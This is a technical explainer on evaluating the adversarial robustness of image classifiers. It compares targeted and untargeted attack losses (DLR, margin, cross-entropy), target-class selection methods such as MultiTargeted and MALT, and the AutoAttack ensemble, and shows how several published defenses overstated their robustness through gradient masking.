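DLR gives the true class a positive weight when the target's logit is below the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits, so the attack starts by raising the true class's logit. Apart from ties, this happens for every target that starts in fourth place or lower. With the fourth class in the example as the target, the weights are (0.25, 0, −1, 0.75). The true class's weight becomes negative once the target's logit rises above that average.

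These differences matter less in practice than you would expect from the weights, at least on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. In Gao and colleagues' comparison of rescalings, the plain targeted margin fooled the network on 5,219 of the 10,000 test images, the probability margin on 5,172 and targeted DLR on 5,078. Targeted DLR succeeded on only two images where the plain margin failed.

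### Why separate targets find more errors

The untargeted margin is the largest logit difference z_t − z_y over all wrong classes t. Suppose the model is linear within the allowed set, so that each difference changes at a constant rate with every pixel. PGD on a single difference then reaches its exact maximum from any starting point, because it moves every pixel to the edge of its range that raises that difference. The highest untargeted margin is the largest of these maxima, so with C classes, C − 1 targeted runs, one for each wrong class, are certain to find an adversarial example if one exists.

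An untargeted run has no such guarantee, as the earlier three-class example with linear logits showed. Gowal and colleagues prove both points for any convex allowed set, and their guarantee for targeted runs also covers models whose logit differences are monotonic but not linear. In one of their drawings of a three-class model, the untargeted attack with two random restarts succeeds only 25 percent of the time, so about one starting point in eight leads to the error.

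Random restarts help even less on images with thousands of pixel values. Random noise raises a logit difference at some pixels and lowers it at others, so most of its effect cancels, while the attack changes every pixel in the direction that raises the difference. If the gradient of the difference has entries of equal size at all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, uniform noise typically changes the difference by only 1/96 as much as the attack can. Unless two wrong classes are nearly tied, almost every restart will begin with the same runner-up class. Setting the target explicitly makes the attack try other classes.

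MultiTargeted, the attack that Gowal and colleagues built on this argument, runs ordinary PGD on z_t − z_y and changes the target class t at every restart. With 180 restarts and nine wrong classes, each class is the target 20 times. They compared it with untargeted PGD, giving each attack 180,000 gradient steps per image. They tuned the untargeted attack's optimizer, loss and step size for each model but kept MultiTargeted's settings fixed, which favors the untargeted attack. The table shows robust accuracy in percent, at a budget of about 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST.

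| Network | Untargeted PGD | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 44.51 | 44.05 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 53.70 | 53.07 |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 88.49 | 88.89 |
| MNIST, second network of the same size | 91.98 | 92.96 |
| MNIST, smaller network | 74.13 | 73.56 |

The gains on CIFAR-10 are about half a point, but MultiTargeted with a single restart per class beat an untargeted attack with hundreds of restarts. Targeting only the two highest-scoring wrong classes beat untargeted PGD with the same number of steps on three of four CIFAR-10 networks.

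On MNIST, the untargeted attack was stronger than MultiTargeted on both larger networks. With nine times as many steps, MultiTargeted matched untargeted PGD there (88.45 and 92.05 percent). Gowal and colleagues attribute this to curvature and tested the idea by collecting every logit's gradients at 100 random points around each of ten test images. On a nearly linear network, these gradients point in only a few directions. By this measure, the CIFAR-10 networks were closer to linear than the MNIST ones, and the small MNIST network, the only one on which MultiTargeted was stronger, was closer to linear than the two larger ones. Three MNIST networks are a small sample, but the pattern fits the theory. On a strongly curved network, even a single logit difference has many local maxima, so the attack may gain more from new starting points than from new targets.

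The choice can also change which defense looks better. On ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255, Gowal and colleagues attacked a robust ResNet-152 and a variant with extra layers meant to remove adversarial noise from the network's internal signals. The variant looked more robust under untargeted PGD, but the two were about equally robust under MultiTargeted. Both networks were trained against attacks aimed at random classes. Gowal and colleagues suggest that an attack can reach fewer wrong classes on the variant, so an untargeted attack is more likely to move toward one it can't reach.

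### Nine targets against five restarts

In a broader comparison, Croce and Hein used Auto-PGD to run untargeted DLR from five random starts and targeted DLR once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, with 100 steps per run. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted attack reduced robust accuracy further in 35 of 36 cases. The median additional reduction was about 2.5 points. The exception was a defense whose output jumps as the image changes, so its gradients are of little use for any target.

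Targeting lowered robust accuracy most on sensible training, by 12.5 points (from 48.41 to 35.93 percent), followed by adversarial interpolation (11.9), feature scattering (11.7), max-margin training (8.5) and two bilateral training networks (nearly 7). Four of these five methods are the ones on which the true class's logit dominates the margin loss's gradient. Aiming at another class changes the attack's direction, and some of the new directions evidently lead to adversarial examples that the untargeted attack misses. Tests by Ma and colleagues suggest that Auto-PGD's large early steps also contribute to these gains.

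Targeted DLR was weaker on six of the nine MNIST networks, by up to 1.4 points, stronger on two and equal on one. This agrees with Gowal's results on the same dataset.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of targeting, because the targeted attack took 900 steps per image and the untargeted one 500, and the two used different denominators. On the Mądry et al. and TRADES networks, targeting gained 1.8 and 0.9 points, about 1.3 and 0.3 points more than in the equal-step comparison above. The extra steps may explain some of that difference, but they can't plausibly explain gains of 12 points.

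### Choosing among hundreds of classes

A targeted attack needs nine runs to cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it needs 999, or about 100,000 gradient steps per image at 100 steps per run, so the evaluator has to choose which classes to target.

The simplest rule for choosing target classes is to take the wrong classes with the highest logits on the unmodified image, which requires one forward pass. AutoAttack uses the top nine. Gao and colleagues found that a much shorter list is often enough. On CIFAR-100, attacking only the three most probable wrong classes reached 99.5 percent of the success rate of attacking all 99, in 3 percent of the time.

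Their minimum-margin attack combines this list with the plain targeted margin and Auto-PGD's step-size rule. It aims at the most probable wrong class first and moves to the next only if the attack fails. The table gives robust accuracy in percent and running time in seconds for adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks with a budget of 8/255. The AutoAttack row shows the standard version, which uses nine targets for two of its four attacks.

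| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted margin, 20 steps | 49.95 (62 s) | 25.60 (64 s) | 54.50 (164 s) |
| 3 targets, 20 steps each | 46.69 (126 s) | 22.98 (91 s) | 49.15 (332 s) |
| 5 targets, 20 steps each | 46.34 (182 s) | 22.72 (137 s) | 48.69 (587 s) |
| 9 targets, 100 steps each | 46.11 (1,421 s) | 22.53 (746 s) | 47.29 (4,431 s) |
| AutoAttack | 46.12 (5,970 s) | 22.53 (2,967 s) | 47.36 (25,116 s) |

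Trying three target classes takes only about twice as much computation as one untargeted run, because the attack stops at the first success. The saving shrinks as models become more robust, because the attack must try all three targets on every image that survives.

In a separate test on the same CIFAR-10 network, three targets with a fixed step size left 48.23 percent accuracy. The targets therefore account for about 1.7 of the 3.3 points gained over the untargeted margin, and the adaptive steps for the rest. On SVHN, the three-target attack was still 1.8 points short of AutoAttack, enough to reverse the ranking of two similar defenses.

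Ranking the classes on an image that has already been attacked can make the attack slightly stronger. Gao and colleagues ranked them on the clean image and on an image changed by a 20-step PGD attack, and attacked the top three each time. The second ranking lowered robust accuracy from 48.23 to 47.92 percent on CIFAR-10, from 52.45 to 51.97 on SVHN and from 23.92 to 23.57 on CIFAR-100. They call the improvement limited and recommend the clean image. But attacking nine classes instead of three lowered accuracy by only 0.4 to 0.6 points and can take 120 more steps, while the new ranking achieved about three quarters or more of that gain with 20 more steps.

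#### Distance instead of logit gap

A high logit doesn't make a class easy to reach if the attack can barely change the gap between it and the true class. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, rank the classes by an estimate of how far the image is from each decision boundary:

distance to class t ≈ (z_y − z_t) / ‖∇z_t − ∇z_y‖.

The numerator is the gap to close, and the denominator is the rate at which the best small change closes it. For a linear classifier, the ratio is the exact length of the shortest change that makes t overtake the true class. In the running example, suppose the gradient differences have length 1 for the second class, 2 for the third and 1.6 for the fourth. The distances are then 4, 3 and 5, so the third class is the best target, although the second has a higher logit.

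The formula gives Euclidean distance. Melamed and colleagues use an L-infinity budget in their experiments. For a linear classifier, the exact distance under that budget divides by the sum of the absolute gradient entries instead, which can change the order of the classes.

MALT computes the score for the 100 classes with the highest logits, which takes 100 backward passes, and then runs Auto-PGD with targeted DLR on the nine best. With 100 steps per target, the total is 1,900 forward and backward passes per image, compared with 9,727 for AutoAttack. Melamed and colleagues found MALT about five times faster than AutoAttack on ImageNet and 3.5 times faster on CIFAR-100, where AutoAttack finishes early on more images.

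MALT lowers robust accuracy only slightly more than AutoAttack does. On five robust ImageNet models, the difference was 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points, or one to three of the 5,000 test images. On four CIFAR-100 models it was 0 to 0.07 points, or at most seven of 10,000 images, and there Melamed and colleagues compared the best of five MALT runs with AutoAttack's published result. Speed is therefore the stronger argument for MALT. Scoring all 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of 100 made no difference on the one model they tried.

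Ranking classes by logits can miss some that would work as targets. On two ImageNet images that only MALT broke, the successful target classes had the 18th- and 52nd-highest logits, outside AutoAttack's list of nine. On one ImageNet model, the top-ranked target also accounted for a larger share of the successful attacks when MALT ranked the classes than when they were ranked by logits.

MALT calculates its ranking once, at the clean image, so it relies on the gradients not changing much within the budget. Melamed and colleagues checked this on robust CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models and found that the gradient changed very little along random directions, but more along adversarial ones. They conjecture that networks are less linear around the images that are hardest to attack, and those are the images where a better choice of target could matter most.

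The FAB attack re-estimates the nearest decision boundary at every step, and its untargeted version needs one gradient per class to do so. This is practical for ten classes, but Croce and Hein had to give FAB fixed targets as well when there were 100 or 1,000.

### When an untargeted loss is the better choice

Targeting helps least when the evaluator has compute for only one short run. A single run toward the most probable wrong class cannot switch if another class turns out to be easier. The Probability Margin Attack comes close to AutoAttack with one untargeted run, so trying more targets can add little when the untargeted loss is good.

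Computation time also matters in adversarial training, which needs an attack for every training image in every pass over the data. Gao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against their three-target attack. This took about twice as long as training against PGD on cross-entropy, but raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.12 to 47.09 percent. Training against the untargeted margin gave 45.26 percent.

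Extra targets also help less when the perturbation budget is small, because the attack can reach only the nearest classes. On the ResNet-18 that Gao and colleagues attacked, going from three targets to nine lowered robust accuracy by 0.03 points at a budget of 4/255, 0.42 at 8/255 and 0.95 at 12/255. The untargeted margin loss was weaker than the nine-target attack by 0.86, 2.14 and 2.94 points at the same budgets.

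With two classes there is only one wrong class, so the targeted and untargeted margin losses are the same. With three classes, two runs with the targeted margin loss cover every wrong class, and the targeted DLR loss is undefined.

With a randomized model, the attacker wants an image that the model gets wrong on most runs, whichever wrong class it predicts each time. Untargeted cross-entropy beat DLR on such models, which fits this goal, but Croce and Hein did not test targeted DLR on them, so aiming at a single class might work as well. An untargeted loss also needs less computation. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step to smooth out the randomness, so a 100-step run takes 2,000 gradient computations, and a separate run for each of nine target classes would bring the total to 18,000.

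## Which defenses hold against one loss and fall to another?

A classifier can survive an attack because few adversarial examples exist within the perturbation budget, or because the attack's loss doesn't guide the search to them. A single robust accuracy figure is not enough to tell these cases apart. Comparing losses helps because a scarcity of adversarial examples limits every attack, while a defense that only masks cross-entropy gradients can fail against another loss.

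Croce and Hein ran Auto-PGD once on cross-entropy and nine times on targeted DLR, with a different target class each time. The table shows robust accuracy in percent for 11 of the CIFAR-10 networks they tested, with a budget of about 8/255. The last column gives the figure published by each defense's developers.

| Defense | Cross-entropy | Targeted DLR | AutoAttack | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
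| Pang and colleagues, new training loss | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Same, with adversarial training | 57.07 | 43.50 | 43.48 | 55.0 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Bilateral training, second network | 69.62 | 29.73 | 26.93 | 66.9 |
| Adversarial interpolation (Zhang and Xu) | 71.40 | 37.54 | 36.45 | 68.7 |
| Feature scattering | 64.42 | 37.29 | 36.64 | 60.6 |
| Sensible training | 56.64 | 35.93 | 34.22 | 57.23 |
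| Max-margin training | 50.12 | 41.74 | 41.44 | 47.18 |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99 | 32.34 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| TRADES | 55.28 | 53.10 | 53.08 | 56.43 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.04 | 47.04 |

Croce and Hein tested 28 CIFAR-10 networks at this budget. The two losses differed by less than 4 points on 17 of them and by at least 7 points on the other 11.

A defense can still have value despite a large difference between losses. Pang and colleagues' first network has no robustness left once the attack changes its loss. Atzmon and colleagues' network loses 38 points of accuracy but keeps about 40 percent, close to Mądry and colleagues' network, so it hides some adversarial examples from cross-entropy attacks but also has fewer of them than an undefended network.

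### When adversarial examples really become rarer

Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, state a condition that rules out adversarial examples altogether. Suppose that changing every pixel value by at most ε can change the logit of class k by at most L_k · ε. No wrong class can then overtake the true one if

z_y − z_r ≥ (L_y + L_max) · ε,

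where L_max is the largest L_k of any class. In the running example the logit gap is 4, so with a budget of 8/255 the condition holds as long as L_y and L_max add up to at most 127.5.

A defense can therefore help by widening the gap or by making the logits change more slowly. Multiplying all the logits by 10 doesn't help, because it multiplies both sides of the condition by 10. The condition doesn't include the gradient of cross-entropy, so training can flatten that gradient without making the model safer.

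The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Computing L_k exactly is impractical for a large network, so Kanai and colleagues replaced it with the sum of the absolute gradient entries at each image. Methods for which a high share of test images failed this approximate condition also had low robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

### Inflated logits: defensive distillation

Defensive distillation trains two networks of the same design. The developer trains the first with a softened softmax, which divides the logits by a constant T, the temperature. The first network's output probabilities then replace the ordinary labels for training the second, also at temperature T. At test time the second network uses the ordinary softmax, with T = 1.

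This procedure inflates the logits. To produce the running example's probabilities at a temperature of 20, a network needs logits of (200, 120, 80, 40), or the same numbers plus a constant. Changing the temperature doesn't change the predicted class, but at temperature 1 the gap between the top two logits is 80, far past the point where 32-bit arithmetic rounds the true class's probability to one. If the temperature were 100 instead of 20, the gap would be 400 and the whole cross-entropy gradient would underflow to zero.

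According to Carlini and Wagner, distillation cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95 to 0.5 percent. Their own attacks, which use the logit margin, succeeded on every image, with or without distillation, under all three measures of the size of a change. This 100 percent success rate means little by itself, because the attacks have no fixed limit on the size of the change and can keep enlarging it until they succeed. More importantly, they found that distillation gave little security benefit over an ordinary network.

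Carlini and Wagner also broke defensive distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They created high-confidence adversarial examples on an undefended network, and the distilled network misclassified them too. Its saturated softmax played no part in creating these images, so their success shows that the distilled network had adversarial examples all along. Carlini and Wagner argue that anyone proposing a new defense should have to show that it stops such transferred examples.

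Atzmon and colleagues' network also has inflated logits, with gaps between them in the thousands. They published a robust accuracy of 43.17 percent, 3 points above AutoAttack's figure, so they had not relied on cross-entropy alone. Their MNIST evaluation was less accurate. They published 97.35 percent, while Croce and Hein measured 99.10 percent under cross-entropy, 94.16 under targeted DLR and 90.86 under Square Attack.

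### Paired and smoothed logits

Other defenses constrain the logits during training. Logit pairing penalizes differences between the logits of two images, such as a photograph and its attacked version, while logit squeezing penalizes large logits. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, a 2018 workshop paper by Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, found that pairing unmodified images with each other and squeezing logits mostly made the attacker's optimization harder without adding real robustness. Pairing an image with its attacked version did help, but less than the method's developers had claimed.

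The 2018 results depended heavily on how the evaluators set up PGD, and Croce and Hein cite the paper as evidence that the step size matters. An evaluator can therefore expose the weakness of logit pairing either by changing the loss or by keeping cross-entropy and tuning the step size and restarts.

Defenses that use label smoothing, which pushes the wrong classes' logits toward a common value, resist both cross-entropy and the logit margin loss. On the adversarial interpolation network, Auto-PGD with five restarts left about 69 percent robust accuracy with cross-entropy, 64 percent with the margin loss and 49 percent with DLR. Targeted DLR lowered it to 37.54 percent. The margin loss closed only 5 of the roughly 32 points between cross-entropy and targeted DLR, although it fixes cross-entropy's failure on a saturated network. This fits the earlier finding that the true class's logit dominates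 the margin's gradient on these networks.

The published figures for adversarial interpolation, feature scattering, sensible training and bilateral training are all within 4 points of the cross-entropy column and at least 23 points above AutoAttack. Cross-entropy therefore overestimates their robustness by about as much as the developers' own tests did. The four methods are more robust than an undefended network but less robust than the network of Mądry and colleagues, which they appeared to beat by 10 points or more.

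### A new training loss

Pang and colleagues replaced the cross-entropy loss used in training with one that pulls a network's last-layer features toward a fixed center for each class. Without adversarial training, the network classified 93.52 percent of unmodified images correctly. Its robust accuracy was 89.48 percent against Auto-PGD, which followed the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, but only 35.82 percent against Square Attack, which makes random changes to square patches of the image.

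Adding adversarial training raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0 to 43.48 percent, close to the 44.04 percent of Mądry and colleagues' network, which has a different and larger architecture. Adversarial training therefore provides nearly all the robustness, and the new loss makes that robustness look larger than it is. The published 55.0 percent would have put the combined defense 8 points ahead of theirs.

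A defense for MNIST by Taghanaki and colleagues fails in a similar way. Its developers reported 64.25 percent accuracy under attack, but Auto-PGD reduced this to 30.50 percent with the cross-entropy loss and to zero with the targeted DLR loss.

### Reweighted training: the geometry-aware method

Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training, or GAIRAT, gives more weight to training images near the decision boundary. It measures closeness by κ, the number of PGD steps needed to fool the current model. With ten steps, the weight before normalization is

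w = ( 1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/10)) ) / 2.

With λ = 3, the value that Kanai and colleagues used for most of training, an image that the network misclassifies immediately gets a weight of about 1. One that it first misclassifies at the eighth attack step gets 0.5, and one that lasts until the tenth gets 0.02. Training then puts little weight on widening the logit gap for images that already withstand the attack.

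*Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) attacked GAIRAT by multiplying the logits before the softmax. Of the factors tested, from 0.01 to 100, 10 worked best. The table compares published results with those of the scaled attack on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031. Friendly adversarial training trains on the mildest images that still fool the model.

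| Training method | 20 steps, published | 20 steps, logits times 10 | 40 steps and 5 restarts, published | 40 steps and 5 restarts, logits times 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.73 | 52.61 | 46.08 | 49.96 |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.79 | 68.63 | 45.80 | 69.30 |
| GAIRAT | 53.76 | 43.89 | 50.32 | 43.27 |

The same change strengthens the attack on GAIRAT by 7 to 10 points and weakens it on the other two methods. Ordinary PGD with 200 small steps had barely reduced GAIRAT's accuracy, so a longer attack would not have revealed this weakness.

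Measurements by Kanai and colleagues suggest why the effect has opposite signs. At the end of training, the logit gap on attacked training images averaged 3.66 for a ResNet-18 trained with standard adversarial training and 0.26 for one trained with GAIRAT. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises the first gap to about 37, where 32-bit arithmetic loses the true class's term in the gradient. The second gap rises only to 2.6, which causes no rounding problem.

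They attribute GAIRAT's apparent strength to its small cross-entropy gradient. With gaps this small, the more likely cause is that multiplying the logits turns the gradient toward the runner-up class, as suggested earlier.

#### Scaling is not the worst case

The 2021 paper left open whether AutoAttack would find more adversarial examples than the scaled attack did. Kanai and colleagues ran a broader comparison, again on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255. The attacks included SPSA, which estimates gradients from queries. The defenses included MAIL, another reweighting method, which uses the probability margin, and their own method, SOVR, which replaces cross-entropy with a different training loss on the images with the smallest logit gaps.

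| ResNet-18 trained with | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 52.5 | 50.0 | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| GAIRAT | 62.0 | 40.0 | 47.4 | 37.7 |
| MAIL | 55.0 | 42.1 | 49.1 | 39.6 |
| Max-margin training | 51.6 | 51.0 | 56.3 | 37.2 |
| SOVR | 50.9 | 51.5 | 57.7 | 49.4 |

GAIRAT's accuracy is 9.5 points higher than that of standard adversarial training under cross-entropy, but 10.3 points lower under AutoAttack. On a larger network, close in size to the one in the 2021 paper, GAIRAT kept 62.9 percent accuracy under cross-entropy, 44.4 under the margin loss and 41.8 under AutoAttack. The scaled attack's best figure is 43.27 percent. The two papers trained their networks separately, so the 1.5-point difference is weak evidence that AutoAttack is stronger than the scaled attack. But the scaled attack uses a single factor for the whole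 network, which is unlikely to be the best choice for every image.

Comparing cross-entropy with the margin loss does not reveal the weakness of max-margin training. The two losses give robust accuracies within 0.6 points of each other, but AutoAttack finds adversarial examples for another 14 percent of the images. Croce and Hein tested a different network trained with this method. Untargeted cross-entropy, margin and DLR attacks all left its robust accuracy between 49 and 51 percent, while targeted DLR lowered it to 41.74 percent. Agreement between untargeted losses therefore does not show that a defense is sound, because all of them can miss wrong classes that a targeted attack can reach.

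Cross-entropy can also underrate a defense, as it does with SOVR. Under cross-entropy, SOVR looks 1.6 points worse than standard adversarial training, but it is 1.5 points better under the margin loss and 1.4 points better under AutoAttack. An evaluator who used only cross-entropy would have rejected a small real improvement.

### Where changing the loss does little

On the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy under cross-entropy and targeted DLR differs by only 0.47 points. With equal steps and restarts, untargeted cross-entropy lowers accuracy about 1 point more than the untargeted margin loss and about 1.5 points more than untargeted DLR. The same group's MNIST network kept 90.57 percent accuracy under both cross-entropy and targeted DLR, but Square Attack lowered it to 88.56 percent.

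Some defenses fail against every loss. Pang and colleagues' earlier defense trains several networks to make different mistakes. One version had a published accuracy of 30.4 percent at a budget of 0.02, but Auto-PGD on cross-entropy reduced it to 0.18 percent. Another version, which adds adversarial training, fell from a published 34.0 percent to 5.02 percent. The developers evidently used a weaker attack, and they could have discovered the problem without changing the loss.

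#### Models with random outputs

Cross-entropy is the better loss for attacking a group of classifiers called JEM. JEM trains one network both to classify images and to model which images are likely. At test time, it can apply random refinement steps to an image before classifying it, and the number in each model's name is the number of steps. The table shows robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255.

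| Model | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | AutoAttack | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEM-0 | 7.19 | 12.63 | 6.36 | 19.8 |
| JEM-1 | 9.15 | 13.85 | 8.15 | 41.8 |
| JEM-10 | 11.69 | 15.88 | 9.92 | 47.6 |

The JEM results fit poorly with Croce and Hein's explanation that cross-entropy helps on randomized models because it keeps lowering confidence in the true class. JEM-0 has so little randomness that Croce and Hein attacked it like a deterministic model, yet it has the largest gap between the losses, 5.4 points. The gap falls to 4.7 on JEM-1 and 4.2 on JEM-10, for which they reused the images made for JEM-0. Untargeted DLR probably works poorly on these networks for some other reason.

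#### Models whose outputs jump

The k-winners-take-all defense by Xiao and colleagues keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which activations are kept, so the output jumps and the gradient at one point gives little information about nearby points.

The table at the start of the section shows a 7.65-point difference between cross-entropy and targeted DLR on this defense, but most of that difference comes from the number of runs. When Croce and Hein ran Auto-PGD with five restarts, robust accuracy was 32.38 percent with cross-entropy, 32.09 with the margin loss and 31.27 with untargeted DLR. FAB, which also relies on gradients, failed on every image.

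Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44 percent in one run of 5,000 queries. With 10,000 queries and ten restarts, it reduced accuracy to 8.0 percent on a sample of 500 images. All the gradient-based losses therefore overstate this defense's robustness by more than 20 points, and switching between them would not have revealed the error.

### Building a loss for one defense

An ordinary attack loss measures whether the classifier errs. Some defenses also include a detector that rejects suspicious images, so the attacker has to fool both the classifier and the detector. Maximizing the logit margin may produce an image with a margin so large that the detector rejects the image because its logits look unnatural.

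Tramèr and colleagues, who built a separate attack for each of thirteen published defenses, recommend starting with a simple attack and adapting its loss to the parts of the defense that stop it. Higher values of the new loss should consistently mean a stronger attack on the whole defense. One way to attack a detector is to modify an image until its internal features or logits match those of an unmodified image from another class. If the attack succeeds, the classifier and the detector both treat the attacked image like an ordinary image of that class.

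Suppose that the image to copy belongs to the second class and has logits (5, 11, 3, 2). The attacker maximizes

L = −‖z(x′) − (5, 11, 3, 2)‖²,

where x′ is the attacked image. For the running example's logits of (10, 6, 4, 2), this is −(25 + 25 + 1 + 0) = −51. At L = 0 the logits match exactly, and a detector that looks only at logits has no reason to reject the image.

The prediction is guaranteed to be wrong once L exceeds −18, because bringing the first class level with the second would take a squared change of at least 3² + 3² = 18. Below that value, the prediction may be right or wrong. The loss also penalizes any mismatch in the third and fourth logits, which the attacker doesn't need to match exactly. An attack using it can therefore fail on an image where a less exact match would have fooled both the classifier and the detector.

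Some adapted attacks don't need a new loss formula. The attack on GAIRAT searched only for the factor on the logits. For randomized defenses, Croce and Hein kept their losses and averaged out the randomness. They also modified Square Attack to accept a change only if it improves the average loss over 20 runs of the model.

### A recent claim: classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, June 2026) reports that reinforcement learning makes image classifiers harder to attack. During training, the network samples a class from its predicted probabilities and receives a reward if that class is correct. The researchers compared it with a network of the same design trained on ordinary cross-entropy.

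On CIFAR-10, a 250-step PGD attack left the ordinary six-layer network with 5.00 percent accuracy and the reinforcement-trained one with 55.77 percent. The attack could change each image by a Euclidean distance of up to 7, which allows a typical change of about 32 brightness levels per pixel value. This distance is four times the largest possible under the usual limit of 8/255 per value. A network without adversarial training should lose almost all its accuracy under an attack this large, so 55.77 percent is a sign that the attack failed.

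Zou and colleagues tested with more than one loss by also running AutoAttack, which uses cross-entropy, targeted DLR, FAB and Square Attack. The table shows the results for all four attacks. The figures never rise from left to right, and the FAB column always equals the one before it, so an image probably counts as broken in a column if that attack or any earlier one succeeded. The last two rows add adversarial training to each method.

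| Training | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | + targeted DLR | + FAB | + Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.42 | 13.58 | 13.58 | 11.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 16.71 | 13.73 | 13.73 | 11.96 |
| Ordinary, adversarial | 24.87 | 21.77 | 21.77 | 19.55 |
| Reinforcement learning, adversarial | 36.27 | 35.4 | 35.4 | 32.41 |

The advantage of reinforcement learning alone nearly disappears in the first column. AutoAttack must have had a smaller budget than PGD, because it left the ordinary network with higher accuracy than PGD did. Yet it reduced the reinforcement-trained network's accuracy from 55.77 to 16.71 percent.

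Zou and colleagues attribute this drop to AutoAttack's adaptive losses. But AutoAttack's first attack, Auto-PGD, maximizes plain cross-entropy, the usual loss for PGD, and adapts only the step size, which it halves when progress stalls. The paper's gradient measurements also point to the step size. During PGD on the reinforcement-trained network, successive gradients had a cosine similarity of about −0.2, compared with 0.8 for the ordinary network. A negative value means that the attack partly reverses direction at each step, as it would if its steps kept overshooting.

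A transfer test also shows that adversarial examples exist for the reinforcement-trained network. Images that PGD made on the ordinary network lowered the reinforcement-trained network's accuracy to 8.29 percent, while images made with that network's own gradients lowered it only to 48.84 percent.

The claim for the combination with adversarial training is stronger. The combined defense leads ordinary adversarial training by 11.4 points under cross-entropy and by 12.9 after all four attacks, so its lead does not depend on one loss. The comparison is still a modest test, because both networks trained against a one-step attack with a small budget of 3/255. PGD also misses many adversarial examples on the combined defense. In the transfer test, the defense's accuracy was 46.91 percent on images made with its own gradients, but 22.56 percent on images made on the ordinary adversarially trained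 network.

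## Does combining several losses beat the best single one?

An evaluator can combine losses in two ways, and both usually beat the best single loss. One is to run a separate attack for each loss and count an image as broken if any attack succeeds, though this often adds very little for the extra computation. The other is to change the loss partway through a single run, which takes no more steps than an ordinary attack.

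### Counting the worst case for each image

Suppose a model classifies ten test images correctly, and an evaluator attacks each one with three losses. A cross marks an image that the attack caused the model to misclassify.

| Attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | × | × | × | × | × | | | | | | 50% |
| Margin | × | × | × | × | | × | | | | | 50% |
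| Targeted DLR | × | × | × | × | | × | × | | | | 40% |
| Any of the three | × | × | × | × | × | × | × | | | | 30% |

Combined robust accuracy can never be higher than robust accuracy under the best single attack, and here it is 10 points lower. The whole gain comes from image 5, which only cross-entropy breaks. The margin attack is as strong as cross-entropy on its own but adds nothing, because targeted DLR also breaks image 6. An attack improves an ensemble only by breaking images that the other attacks don't, and robust accuracy under that attack alone doesn't show how many of those there are.

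This rule can understate the accuracy of a randomized model. If such a model misclassifies an image 10 percent of the time without any attack, it has a 41 percent chance of making at least one mistake in five tries. Croce and Hein therefore ran each attacked image through the model five times. For every test image, they kept the attacked version that the model misclassified most often, then measured accuracy on those versions.

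### The four members of AutoAttack

AutoAttack uses this accounting with four attacks, whose settings stay the same for every model.

| Attack | Work per image | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, untargeted | 1 run of 100 steps | Widely used, and the strongest on randomized defenses |
| Auto-PGD on targeted DLR | 9 targets, 100 steps each | Unaffected by the scale of the logits, and usually the strongest |
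| FAB, targeted | 9 targets, 100 steps each | Looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and works on some models with masked gradients |
| Square Attack | 1 run of 5,000 queries | Uses no gradients |

Of AutoAttack's four attacks, only the first two differ mainly in their loss. The other two search in different ways, so AutoAttack also covers failures that no change of loss would fix. Testing an image that survives all four attacks takes 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries. AutoAttack also remains a common test outside robustness research. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes it as a popular benchmark and runs it on 1,024 images for each model.

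### How much the ensemble adds

On most adversarially trained networks, AutoAttack is barely stronger than its best component attack. In Croce and Hein's results for 28 CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of about 8/255, the difference is at most 0.3 points on 20 networks and at most 0.03 on half. The table gives robust accuracy for two typical networks and the five with the largest gains.

| Defense | Best member | Best member's figure | AutoAttack | Gain |
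|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | Targeted DLR | 53.10 | 53.08 | 0.02 |
| Mądry and colleagues | Targeted DLR | 44.28 | 44.04 | 0.24 |
| Adversarial interpolation | Targeted DLR | 37.54 | 36.45 | 1.09 |
| Sensible training | FAB | 35.41 | 34.22 | 1.19 |
| Bilateral training, first network | FAB | 31.19 | 29.35 | 1.84 |
| k-winners-take-all | Square Attack | 20.44 | 18.50 | 1.94 |
| Bilateral training, second network | FAB | 29.10 | 26.93 | 2.17 |

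The gains are larger on defenses that mislead some of the attacks, because the attacks then fail on different images. On six randomized models at the same budget, the ensemble beat its best member by 0.8 to 3.8 points.

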